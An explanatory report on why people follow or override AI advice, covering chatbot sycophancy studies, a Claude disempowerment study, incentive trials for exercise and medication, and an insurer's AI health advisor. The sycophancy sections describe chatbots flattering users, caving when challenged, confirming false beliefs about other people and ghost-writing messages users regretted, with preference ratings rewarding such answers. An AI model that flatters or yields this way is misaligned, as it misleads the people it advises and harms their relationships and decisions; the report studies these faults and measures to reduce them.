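| Different aims | She would rather visit her neighbour | Ask what she wants and advise on that | Yes, unless it would seriously harm someone |
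| Effort | Half an hour is too long after work | Suggest something easier | Yes, after offering the easier option |
| Distrust | She suspects the insurer's motives | Remove the conflict of interest, or let her test the advice cheaply | Yes, until the advisor has earned her trust |
| Forgetting | She meant to go and it slipped her mind | A reminder at a time she chose | There is no decision to respect |

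Asking people what they know that the advisor doesn't would improve on the adherence-aware model, which treats every override as random. But people can misjudge how much their private knowledge matters, as the bail judges often did. If Ruth says that walking is bad for all knees, the advisor should tell her that this is false. If she still refuses to walk, it should drop the subject, because the choice affects her own health.

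Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe research by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca on managers who overrode a pricing tool, apparently because they paid more attention to stock and sales than to revenue. The researchers tried to correct this by making revenue more prominent. That is reasonable when a firm has hired someone to earn revenue, but Ruth's insurer has no similar right to decide how she spends her evenings.

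It is sometimes sensible to save effort by not following a recommendation. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study of doctors who rearranged their assigned tasks to do similar ones together. This reduced the mental effort of switching between tasks, although it may have made the doctors less productive in the long run. An advisor that counts only health benefits will overlook this kind of effort.

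Removing a conflict of interest may reduce distrust. In *Same bank, same clients but different pricing*, Meyer, Loos and colleagues studied a bank that began offering a flat fee for trading mutual funds. Clients who had used the bank's advice before sought and followed more of it after switching to the flat fee, and their portfolios became more efficient. The researchers suggest the flat fee increased trust in the advisor. But only 1.26% of clients adopted it, and they may already have been planning to use more advice.

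Distrust can also persist because people don't test it. In the laboratory, algorithm aversion appeared after people saw a machine make mistakes, but someone who never follows an advisor may not find out whether its advice is good. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which even a rational person can keep overruling a machine indefinitely, because she sees results only for some of her choices. A short trial could help. Ruth could try walking for two weeks while using a glucose monitor before deciding whether to believe the advisor.

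Forgetting is the easiest problem to treat, although it's hard to separate from putting things off. In the Peruvian experiment, some cases also had a suggested completion date, chosen at random, which raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points. The dates may have reminded analysts about a case, helped them plan, or made them feel watched. A reminder helps Ruth do what she has already decided to do, but it becomes nagging if she has changed her mind, so she should be able to turn it off easily.

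### From paid work to private life

Penda's managers could see the alerts and the final notes for more than 8,000 checks a day, and they had the authority to coach staff who ignored the tool. A company that wanted to do this for Ruth would have to monitor what she does in the evenings. She might agree, but she could also delete the app if it ranked her against her neighbours.

Work also gives people more chances to learn. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests they were learning to avoid common mistakes. Ruth might learn in the same way from a year of walks, but Daniel has few chances to learn because he rarely resigns.

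Following advice is often much easier at work than in personal life. A clinician can correct a prescription with a few keystrokes, but the patient then has to take the tablets for months. How often clinicians follow a recommendation is therefore a poor guide to how often patients will, even when the recommendation is the same.

Ruth may also be right to refuse advice more often than a merchant, because she knows far more about her own life than a merchant knows about demand for brake pads. However, nobody checks her decisions, and she has nothing like the retailer's profit figures to show her which refusals were mistakes. Having more at stake doesn't guarantee that people use good advice. The German investors were risking their own money, and most still ignored it.

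Penda's lesson about timing probably does apply at home. Its clinicians found it awkward to change a plan they had already explained to a patient, so the tool had to give its advice earlier. Ruth is unlikely to go for a walk if the suggestion comes after she has changed into her pyjamas.

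## What chat records show about advisors that give way to the user

The red alerts in Nairobi stayed red until a clinician changed the notes. A chatbot may instead change its advice when a user argues with it, or agree with the user from the start. This sycophancy can produce high adherence without improving anyone's choices. Chat records contain both the advice and the user's reaction, so researchers can use them to measure how often an advisor gives way.

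### How often Claude gives way

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. In about 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. Requests for facts or general opinions did not count. Health and wellness made up 27% of the guidance conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

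An automatic classifier, itself a Claude model, then checked for sycophancy based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

| Guidance conversations | Share with sycophantic behaviour |
|---|---|
| All topics | 9% |
| Relationships | 25% |
| Spirituality | 38% |
| User pushed back | 18% |
| User did not push back | 9% |

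Relationships accounted for the most sycophantic conversations, although spirituality had the highest rate of sycophancy. Of all guidance conversations, 12% were about relationships, and 25% of those were sycophantic. That is about 3 in every 100 guidance conversations, or a third of the 9 in 100 that were sycophantic on any topic.

Anthropic attributes the higher rate in relationship conversations partly to pushback, which occurred in 21% of them and in 15% of other conversations on average. Pushback can explain only a little of the difference. If it raises the rate from 9% to 18%, 6 more conversations with pushback per 100 would add about half a percentage point, but the rate for relationships was 16 points above the overall rate. A more likely reason is that Claude heard only one side of the story. It often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, or helped users see romantic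 interest in ordinary friendliness.

Anthropic used these patterns to write invented relationship conversations to train its next models. It then tested the models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, presenting the earlier replies as the new model's own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and it was also less sycophantic on other topics.

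Anthropic made this measurement itself, using its own model as the grader. The test used conversations that earlier Claude models had handled badly, so the rate in ordinary use may not have halved. Anthropic also says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

The study has no data on what users did afterwards, or whom they would have asked instead. Only 22% mentioned another source of support, such as family or a professional, and some said they were using AI because they couldn't afford a professional. A sycophantic answer may therefore be the only opinion some users hear.

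### What is known about ChatGPT

The newest figures for ChatGPT come from the internal document behind the 15% estimate for life advice, which an OpenAI employee gave to the New York Times (Faisal, 2026, *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*). According to Infobae, nearly half of the life-advice conversations concern conflicts with other people. That would be about 7% of all ChatGPT conversations, while about 0.7% of Claude's conversations seek guidance on relationships (12% of 6%). The companies probably define their categories differently, but poor relationship advice may affect a much larger share of ChatGPT's conversations than of Claude's.

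OpenAI's researchers found that ChatGPT could inflame users' emotions and gave firm answers to unanswerable questions, such as whether a partner will love the user again. News reports on their document give no rate for either fault, so neither can be compared with Claude's 25% rate.

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced MentalHealthBench, a test that more than 80 psychologists and psychiatrists helped create. Ámbito's *Cerca del 15 % de los chats de ChatGPT piden consejos de vida* reports that it checks whether a chatbot asks for enough information, respects the user's ability to decide, and recognises when someone needs professional help. These are sensible checks, but as with the medical chatbots, a model can do well on a test and still fail to help its users.

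Informal tests are hard to interpret. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and ChatGPT only partly agreed. In a new conversation, the journalist claimed that social media had made people lonelier, and ChatGPT replied "Broadly, yes". This could be sycophancy, but a model that consistently favoured the view that social media makes people lonelier would give the same two answers.

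### Advice that makes people less willing to apologise

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how often models take the user's side and how this affects people. The paper appeared in *Science*, following their 2025 preprint with the same title.

Eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, answered 3,027 requests for advice that people had already answered. Of the human answers that took a clear position, 39% endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do. The models seem to have done so nearly 90% of the time on average. That is the average if the "49% more often" reported in *Science* means 49 percentage points, rather than a relative increase, which would give 58%. Lee (2026) argues for percentage points in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on sycophancy, and the paper's chart gives differences from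 the 39% baseline. The highest-scoring model reached 94%, 55 points above the human figure.

That average covers only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's actions. The typical model gave 885 of these, so the average leaves out about 70% of its answers.

The models also judged 2,000 quarrels in which members of a Reddit forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, and the models cleared the writer in 51% of them. According to the preprint, the models had to reply with only one of two verdicts, so tossing a coin would have given about the same result. This shows that users can't rely on the models to tell them when they are at fault. To show a bias towards the user, the test would also need quarrels in which Reddit had cleared the writer.

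Three experiments with 2,405 people in the US tested the effects of sycophantic advice. In two, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post whose writer the forum had blamed, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat their actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

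| Experiment | Participants | Felt more "in the right" | Less willing to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled human or AI | 801 | 43% | 21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% | 10% |

The percentages compare people who received support with people who received criticism. Willingness to repair combined ratings of whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change their behaviour. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who received criticism. Neither making the tone warmer nor labelling the advice as human detectably changed the effect on people's judgements.

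In an exploratory analysis, the supportive replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often. A chatbot that agreed with Daniel that his manager had betrayed him could easily leave out her perspective, and so give him no reason to ask whether her boss had made the decision.

The experiments had no neutral group, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from support making people less willing to apologise and how much from criticism making them more willing. Cheng and colleagues say people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral group difficult to create. In the live chats, nobody established who was at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined conflicts avoid that problem, but admitting fault is easy when the fault belongs to an invented person.

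Cheng also told Stanford University (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations. That is possible, but these experiments couldn't test it because each participant read only one reply or had only one conversation.

Participants preferred the version that supported them. They rated its answers 9–15% higher for quality, trusted it more, and in the live chat were 13% more willing to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair", although it had instructions to take their side.

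In a newer experiment by Hall and Hart, which Lee (2026) describes in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that supported their view, one that challenged it, or a popular model with no special instructions. People enjoyed the supportive chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. Those with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies. The popular model had much the same effects as the supportive chatbot, which suggests that chatbots are similarly supportive by default.

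### Messages that users sent and regretted

A user can also give way to the advisor. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. Deferring to someone else doesn't count in itself, because a patient who follows a good doctor's advice may be acting as she would want.

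A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. It looked for Claude confirming false beliefs, users handing over moral judgements, and users handing over decisions or actions that involve their values. A Claude model rated each as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe".

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

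These rates are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

The study also found signs that the harm had happened in 0.018% of conversations, about 270 in the sample, where users appeared to have acted against their own values. In about 50 of these, users had sent messages that Claude had written or helped with to romantic interests, former partners or relatives. Many quickly regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Some of the messages led to arguments or rejection.

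In other conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for users over 50 to 100 exchanges, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Users sent the messages with few or no changes, then came back for the next one.

The true number of regretted actions is probably higher than 270, because the study could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed it. If Daniel sent a resignation letter Claude had written and regretted it the next morning, he might tell his wife and never mention it to Claude. But a message can go badly without being a mistake, and some of these relationships may have been ending anyway.

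### Why user ratings can reward bad advice

Developers often train chatbots partly on human preferences. People compare answers, a "preference model" learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and training rewards the chatbot for answers that the preference model scores highly.

Suppose 100 people in Daniel's position compare two answers, and 55 prefer "you're right, send it" to "wait until morning". The preference model learns to score the first answer higher. A chatbot trained hard to maximise that score could then give the first answer almost every time, even though 45 people preferred the second. The 100 people gave their ratings the same night, so the result would be the same even if most of them would have been glad a month later to have waited.

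Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when users seemed to have acted on a false belief. It was well below average when they had acted against their own values, partly because the study used expressions of regret as one sign of these cases. Ratings can therefore discourage harmful advice when users notice the harm in time, but users who never discover that a belief is false may keep approving of the advice that strengthened it.

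The evidence that training makes this worse is less clear. Sharma and colleagues took 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as the answers in general, so the preference model did little to correct the problem. It was trained to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, and a model trained only on users' approval might do worse.

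Developers can train against sycophancy. When training Opus 4.7, Anthropic rewarded answers that followed its written rules for Claude's behaviour rather than answers that users liked. Lee also describes a Georgia Tech simulation in which an instruction not to simply agree led to 73.8% fewer replies that supported delusions.

OpenAI has acknowledged that a 2025 update made GPT-4o "overly flattering or agreeable", and says it has fixed this. The commercial incentive to flatter users is harder to remove, because people are more willing to return to a chatbot that takes their side.

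Avatars may be especially prone to giving way to the user, because their makers usually want them to seem warm. The Indian Express' *Your AI buddy is a sycophant, not a friend* describes a 2026 study in *Nature* in which making models warmer made them more likely to confirm users' false beliefs. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a warm tone made no detectable difference when the content stayed the same. Warmth is probably harmful mainly when it changes what the advisor says.

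### When the advisor should give way, and when the user should

Advisors that yield too much and users who defer too much are often found together. In Sharma and colleagues' records, when Claude distorted a user's beliefs, it most often did so by confirming what the user already thought, most commonly about another person's thoughts or feelings. Daniel could tell a chatbot that his manager is dishonest, hear it agree, and then let it write his letter because it seems to have reached that conclusion on its own.

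Making the advisor firmer helps only if it can tell good plans from bad ones. Suppose 100 people bring plans to an advisor and 40 of the plans are bad. An advisor that always agrees stops none of the bad plans. A firmer one objects to 30 of them and to 9 of the 60 good plans. If a third of users give way when it objects, they drop 10 bad plans and 3 good ones. If all of them give way, they drop 30 bad plans and 9 good ones, so it helps when more users defer.

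An advisor that has heard only one side of a quarrel may be unable to tell a good plan from a bad one. Suppose 40 out of 100 plans are bad and the advisor objects to 50 of the 100 at random. If everyone gives way, they drop about 20 bad plans and 30 good ones, so they would have done better with an advisor that always agreed.

For most people who ask about relationships, sycophancy seems to be the more common problem. It appeared in a quarter of guidance conversations about relationships, and users who return to a chatbot because it agrees with them may come to rely on it more. Deference is probably more dangerous for the small number of people in crisis. About 1 in 300 of the December conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, and Sharma and colleagues found that vulnerable users were more likely to have conversations that could disempower them.

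A good advisor should therefore be firm about what it can't know. It can tell Daniel that it has heard only his account, ask what his manager would say, and refuse to call her dishonest however often he insists. It should give way when he supplies a relevant fact or says what matters most to him, much as Forethought's draft text proposes. If he wants help with the letter, it could ask him to put the main points in his own words first. Some users would find this annoying, but surprising advice doesn't necessarily put people off. Participants in the UK trial were more likely to report following such advice.

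### Following users after the conversation

Anthropic proposes interviewing people after they receive guidance. These interviews would be more useful if the company also recorded what each person had been planning before the conversation. If Daniel already meant to stay in his job and the chatbot told him to stay, its agreement may have been good advice rather than sycophancy. A month later, researchers could ask what he did and whether he was glad he did it. If the guidance was about a quarrel, they could also ask the other person, as long as both agreed to take part.

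Linking chats to outcomes wouldn't be enough to show cause and effect. People who ask a chatbot to write their messages may already have worse relationships than people who write their own. To address this, a developer could randomly assign consenting users to either its usual advisor or a firmer one, then compare everyone's outcomes by the advisor they were assigned (an intention-to-treat comparison).

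Rare harms would need a different approach, because at the rate Sharma and colleagues detected, about two in 10,000 ordinary conversations would show signs that someone had acted against their own values. Researchers would find more by asking people who had requested a draft message whether they sent it and what happened next. They could also check whether people who gave a conversation a thumbs up were any less likely to regret it a month later. If they weren't, developers would have good reason to stop training advisors on immediate ratings.

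## Trials of paying people to follow healthy guidance

A controller that wants people to follow advice can pay them as well as flatter them. Ruth's insurer, for example, could give her £10 for every month in which she walks on 20 evenings.

Most trials of such rewards paid people to exercise or take tablets without giving them an AI advisor. The results still apply to two of the steps between advice and better health, because Ruth has to take the walk and keep walking regularly, whoever suggested it. But the researchers paid for things that doctors already recommend. An AI advisor will sometimes recommend the wrong thing, and paying people to follow its advice would then reward them for doing the wrong thing, much as the bonus did in the pension example.

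### Nine cents for going back to the gym

*Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman et al., 2021) compared 54 four-week programmes designed to get members of an American gym chain to exercise. The gyms recorded each visit by the 61,293 participants. According to CBS News, simple programmes encouraged members to plan their workouts, texted them 30 minutes before each one, and gave them points worth about 22 cents per visit.

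Members of the control group went to the gym 1.48 times a week. Collins, in *Megastudy scepticism*, counts 53 comparisons with this group, of which 24 showed a significant increase, ranging from 0.14 to 0.40 visits a week (9% to 27%). The most effective programme paid members a 9-cent bonus for returning after a missed workout. Another offered larger rewards, worth $1.75, and increased visits by about as much (0.37 a week).

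Milkman told CBS News that the amounts were trivial and that the bonus worked by drawing attention. Earlier research on a Canadian programme also suggests that the number of points mattered less than the type, timing and content of the reward (*Tracked Physical Activity Levels Before and After a Change in Incentive Strategy*). But the gym programmes combined rewards with plans and reminders, so the money may explain only part of their effect.

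Most of the effect did not last. Ventura Breeze, a local newspaper, reports that the researchers counted visits for ten more weeks, and only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks. That is about four of the 53, and two or three would pass the usual statistical test by chance even if none had a lasting effect. But when Milkman and colleagues looked only at the programmes that had worked at first, they found some carry-over, in about the same proportion as in previous research. Combining data from thousands of members can reveal a remaining effect that is too small to detect in each programme separately.

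Impartial judges also failed to predict which programmes would work best. Developers who want to add rewards to an advisor should therefore test several kinds instead of trusting their own guesses or those of experts.

### Wellness programmes at work

Going to the gym more often for a month may not improve anyone's health. *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (Song and Baicker, 2019) looked for improvements over 18 months in a trial with 32,974 employees, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Economic, Health Outcomes Minimally Impacted by Workplace Wellness Programs* (2019). The trial randomly selected which of 160 worksites of BJ's Wholesale Club, an American retailer, got a wellness programme. The programme had several parts, including money for taking part, according to J-PAL's *Workplace Wellness Programs to Improve Employee Health Behaviors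 in the United States*.

At sites with the programme, the share of employees who said they were actively managing their weight was 13.6 percentage points higher. But Song and Baicker found no significant difference in clinical measures of health, healthcare spending, absence from work, job performance or how long people stayed in their jobs. Employees may have learned to give healthier-sounding answers in surveys, or they may have made real changes that were too small to show up in the clinical measures.

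Jim Pshock, who runs a wellness company, told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that the rewards may have been too small. He said amounts under $400 mostly pay for "things people were going to do anyway". His company might benefit if employers spent more, and in the gym study, a few cents changed behaviour for a month. But losing enough weight to change a blood test is much harder than making one extra gym visit every two or three weeks, so he may be right that the rewards were too small to improve health. An editorial published alongside the trial suggested focusing on employees at higher risk, or on behaviours with larger benefits.

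The University of Illinois ran a similar trial among its own staff. *Outcomes Associated with Participation in the Illinois Workplace Wellness Study* (Payne, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,834 employees who were randomly assigned to be offered the programme or not and who answered surveys for three years. After the first year, the programme had no effect on healthcare spending or health outcomes.

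Payne and colleagues point out that most evidence for wellness programmes comes from comparing people who took part with people who did not. This comparison can be misleading because people choose whether to take part, just as people in the GPT-4o trial chose whether to follow the advice. A trial like the one in Illinois allows both this comparison and a randomised one on the same programme, and the two can give completely different results.

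For example, suppose an employer offers a useless programme to 1,000 randomly chosen employees and not to another 1,000. In each group, half are the kind of people who would join. Their healthcare costs $400 a month, with or without the programme, and everyone else's costs $600.

| Comparison | Average monthly cost | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|
| People who joined, and people who were offered the programme but declined | $400 and $600 | $200 |
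| Everyone offered the programme, and everyone not offered it | $500 and $500 | $0 |

The employer would save nothing, even though every figure in the first comparison is correct. Surveying more employees would only make the estimate of the misleading $200 more precise.

### An Apple Watch that costs more if you sit still

Self-selection is the main difficulty with a much larger study of members of the insurer Vitality. *Incentives and physical activity* (Hafner, Pollard and van Stolk, 2018) analysed records from 422,643 members in the UK, the US and South Africa, about 91,000 of whom had bought a discounted Apple Watch. Vitality's parent company, Discovery, commissioned the study from the research institute RAND Europe and supplied the data.

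In the UK, a member paid £29 for the watch and then up to £12.50 a month for two years, depending on how active she was. She paid nothing in months when she earned at least 160 points, for example by walking 12,500 steps on 20 days. The total ranged from £29 for a member who earned at least 160 points every month to £329, the normal price, for one who never reached 40.

Loss framing presents a reward as something a person already has and will lose if she falls short. In a trial of 105 heart patients that Hafner and colleagues describe, people received $14 each week and lost $2 for every day they missed their step goal. Someone who met the goal on five days kept $10, the same amount she would have earned if she had been paid $2 for each of those days. Loss framing is meant to make people work harder to avoid losing $2 than they would to gain it.

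Those patients walked about 1,000 steps a day more than a control group, and were still walking more eight weeks after the payments stopped. But the control group got no money, so the trial can't show that the framing mattered. A better test, with 281 overweight employees, compared several ways of paying people to walk 7,000 steps a day. Only the loss-framed payments worked significantly better than no payment. That doesn't prove they were better than ordinary rewards, which may have narrowly missed significance. The advantage disappeared once payments ended.

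Hafner and colleagues compared members who bought the watch with members who received only Vitality's weekly rewards, such as a free coffee or a cinema ticket. After buying the watch, people recorded an average of 4.8 more active days a month, a 34% increase. The watch buyers got a new device, a much larger reward and loss framing together, so the study can't separate the effects of the three.

The watch may also have recorded activity that a phone would have missed because the member wasn't carrying it. To check, Hafner and colleagues looked at members who had already used a heart-rate tracker, and at visits that gyms had verified.

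| | UK | US | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active days, all members who bought the watch | +28% | +31% | +44% |
| Active days, members who already had a heart-rate tracker | +11% | +26% | +14% |
| Verified gym visits, members who already went to a gym | +10% | +8% | +11% |

They expected smaller increases in these groups because their members were already more active. But in the UK, people who already had a tracker recorded 13.5 active days a month before buying the watch, compared with 13.2 for all buyers, so this explains little of the drop there. Better recording could account for much of the 28% increase in the UK, but it can't explain the extra gym visits, so some people probably did exercise more.

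It is harder to tell whether the scheme caused the change. Hafner and colleagues compared each member's activity with that same member's past activity, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as a love of running. They also found no sign that buyers were already becoming more active in the two months before they got the watch. However, that check would miss anyone who decided to get fit and ordered a watch the next day. The study also left out everyone who had since quit Vitality, some of whom may have bought a watch and given up.

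Hafner and colleagues mostly write that the watch was "associated with" more activity. Vitality claimed in its announcement, *Largest study on behavior and physical activity leads a global commitment* (2018), that its incentives "deliver dramatic and sustained improvements" and estimated that the change would add two years of life. The study measured activity only while people were still paying for the watch and did not measure anyone's health.

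### A lottery for taking heart medicine

Medication is a good test of rewards because researchers know that the tablets work if people take them. *Effect of Electronic Reminders, Financial Incentives, and Social Support on Outcomes After Myocardial Infarction* (Volpp, Troxel and colleagues, 2017) tested a combined programme on patients who had recently had a heart attack. The patients had electronic pill bottles and could win money in a lottery.

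*A pilot randomized clinical trial of gamification to increase medication adherence* summarises the results of this and similar trials. The programme combined reminders, money and social support. It did not significantly increase how often patients took their statins, aspirin or other heart medicines, or reduce further heart attacks and similar events. This suggests that none of the three did much for these patients. A success would have been less informative because any of the three could have caused it.

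In other trials, a daily lottery raised adherence to statins, which lower cholesterol, by 13 to 19 percentage points. Daily text messages without payment worked equally well. Neither had a detectable effect on LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind that statins reduce. Small guaranteed payments did not raise adherence to aspirin or the blood thinner warfarin. In two large trials that made heart medicines free, patients said they took more of them but did not have fewer cardiovascular problems.

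The gains in adherence may have been too small to show up in a blood test. Suppose taking a statin every day lowers LDL by 60 points, and taking it half the days lowers it by 30. Raising adherence by 16 percentage points would then lower LDL by only about 10 points on average, which a small trial could easily miss.

An AI advisor can already send text messages for almost nothing. If Ruth misses her tablets because she forgets them, her insurer should try reminders before paying her.

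### Paying for what people already do

A reward for each visit also goes to people who would have come anyway. In the gym study, the simple programme with 22-cent rewards raised visits by 9%, from 1.48 to about 1.62 a week. The gym therefore rewarded nearly 12 visits for each additional one, at a cost of about $2.50. If members earned the larger reward of $1.75 at every visit, the gym rewarded five visits for each additional one, at a cost of $8.75.

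The same was true of the Apple Watch. Even if the scheme caused the whole increase in the UK, about four in five of buyers' recorded active days would have happened without it. If the true effect was the 11% seen in people who already had a tracker, the figure is nine in ten.

This objection is weak when rewards are tiny. Milkman told Penn Today that most of the gym programmes would cost roughly 75 cents per person per month. The objection matters more when an insurer pays most of the price of a watch, unless the people who respond are those with the most to gain.

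Vitality's watch offer seemed to help high-risk members the most when they accepted it, but so few did that it had less effect on them as a group. Among UK members who were obese and had been among the least active, those who bought the watch recorded 5.7 more active days a month, compared with 3.6 for all buyers. Some of that increase was probably natural recovery, because Hafner and colleagues had selected people whose recorded activity was unusually low. Only 6% of this group bought the watch, compared with 25% of all UK members in the study. For every 100 members who could have bought one, that comes to about 34 extra active days a month in the high-risk group and 90 overall.

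An insurer could instead reward people for doing more than they used to. Vitality's weekly targets in the US and South Africa partly did this by rising when a member kept meeting them. In the US, the targets also fell when a member kept missing them, so someone could idle for a few weeks and then collect rewards for meeting an easy target.

### Gaming the measure

An incentive program can pay only for what it can record. *Effect of Financial Incentives for Process, Outcomes, or Both on Cholesterol Level Change* used electronic pill bottles, which detect when someone opens the bottle but not whether they swallow the tablet. Similarly, gym entry records don't show whether someone exercised.

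In the statin trials, people who could win money opened their bottles more often, but their cholesterol didn't improve. Cheating may not explain this, because people who received only text messages showed the same pattern and had nothing to gain by cheating. Some patients may have been taking tablets from a weekly pill box, then switched to the electronic bottle when a message or a lottery reminded them to use it. Their recorded adherence would rise although they were taking as many tablets as before.

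In the Apple Watch study, verified gym visits rose, which is evidence that members were not only collecting points. But members did respond to what earned points. In the US, light activity (such as a day with 5,000 steps) earned nothing towards the watch. It rose briefly after people got the watch and then returned to its old level, while more strenuous activity stayed higher, as Vitality wanted. If Vitality had given more points for the wrong kind of exercise, members might have responded just as strongly.

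Even without cheating, people may choose the activity that pays over the one that is better for them. If Ruth's insurer pays for steps, she may give up swimming, which is easier on her bad knee, and walk instead. Her recorded activity would go up, but she might be worse off. Requiring proof, as Vitality did in the US by counting only gym visits of at least 30 minutes, makes cheating harder but doesn't prevent this. An advisor that knew about her knee could recommend swimming, but she would lose money by following that advice.

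### Weakening a person's own motive

Another worry is that someone who is paid to walk will come to think of walking as a job, and stop when the payments end. A return to old habits isn't enough to show this. Suppose Ruth walks on three evenings a week, increases to five when her insurer pays her, and goes back to three when the payments end. The payments did no lasting good or harm. If she instead drops to two, while similar people who were never paid still walk on three, the payments have probably weakened her own reasons for walking.

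In most of the exercise trials, paying people and then stopping seems to have done no harm. A review of 11 trials, cited by Hafner and colleagues, concluded that exercise falls after rewards end, and only one of the trials found that it stayed higher for more than a year. The overweight employees ended up level with people who had never been paid. The heart patients stayed ahead for at least eight weeks, as did gym members, on average, when their programmes had worked. However, the title of a 2012 paper by Moller and colleagues, which Hafner and colleagues also cite, says that financial motivation "undermines maintenance" in a diet and exercise programme.

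Interviews with patients from a statin trial give some support to the worry. *Qualitative Exploration of Barriers to Statin Adherence and Lipid Control* compares 27 people whose cholesterol had improved a lot with 27 whose cholesterol had not. Most of those who improved said the money had not motivated them much, and one said no amount would have made a difference. People who had not improved were more likely to say the money had motivated them.

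This could mean that wanting to be healthy works better than wanting the money. It doesn't show that the money weakened anyone's wish to be healthy, and people who succeed may prefer to credit themselves. The groups may also have differed in how much they needed the money. Of those who improved, 25 said their earnings had not changed their usual spending, compared with 15 of the others. The others may have been poorer and had more problems besides high cholesterol.

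A person's motive for exercising or taking tablets matters only if it affects what she does later, since an evening walk lowers Ruth's blood sugar just as much if she does it for £10. In personal relationships, most of an act's value can depend on the motive. If Daniel's employer paid him to follow an advisor's suggestion that he apologise to his manager, he might well apologise, but she would have little reason to believe he meant it.

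## How those who control an advisor can shape the reasons to follow it

Researchers in the reward trials paid people to do things doctors already recommended. An insurer or employer that runs its own advisor can choose both the recommendation and the reward.

Whoever controls Ruth's advisor decides what it aims at, such as her health, lower claims or more sales. They also decide how much to tell her about that aim and the reasons for each suggestion, what she gains by following the advice or loses by refusing, and who can see the record of what she did. An insurer could do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, it could give Ruth excellent advice and explain it fully, then raise her premium because the record shows that she rarely follows the advice.

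### An insurer that chooses each member's next action

In November 2025, Vitality, the insurer behind the Apple Watch offer, announced Vitality AI, an advisor that combines Google's Gemini models with Vitality's data on its members. According to Google Cloud's *Vitality and Google Partner to Bring AI-Powered Health Solutions to Millions* (2025), the data have more than 2,800 dimensions, covering members' habits, medical risks and "propensity for incentives", meaning how readily rewards change what they do.

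The software picks a "next best action" for each member. According to Vitality's brochure, it estimates how much each action would improve the member's long-term health and how likely she is to complete it. For Ruth, the action might be an evening walk, a blood test or an earlier bedtime. Vitality also offers personalised rewards. Members collect points and move up from Bronze to higher tiers, which can reduce their renewal price or their excess (the part of a claim they pay themselves), according to Computer Weekly's *Insurer Vitality forges closer ties with Google for AI-powered customer health boost*.

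Emile Stipp, who runs Vitality AI, explained more of the design in *Vitality launches AI insights and platform with Google* (Thomas, 2025). The models use insurance claims and learn from the actions people don't take as well as those they do. Stipp gave an example that also fits Ruth, in which the software may have no record of a member's knee injury until she claims for treatment. As far as possible, members can click on a recommendation to see the data behind it, so Ruth could notice that her injury is missing from it.

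This kind of disclosure is useful, and better than most chatbots offer. But the system also calculates what the likely effect of a change in behaviour is worth to the insurer, and Stipp didn't mention showing members that figure.

Vitality AI builds on a South African system called Personal Health Pathways. Discovery's *South African innovation at the heart of global health transformation* reports that the system had reached over 433,000 members, who had earned more than R35 million in rewards, or about R80 each. Vitality (2026) announced the full British launch of one feature, personalised step targets, in July 2026. Randall's *Vitality AI targets rising employer costs with health data* (2026) reports that the company began offering Vitality AI to US employers that September.

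### Where the insurer and the member want different things

Adrian Gore, who runs Vitality's parent company Discovery, told TechCentral that when people get healthier, "they benefit – and so do we". Healthier members make fewer claims, and the insurer can spend part of the saving on rewards and lower premiums. This argument has some merit, because an insurer loses money if its advice makes people ill, whereas a company selling vitamin pills profits whether or not they work.

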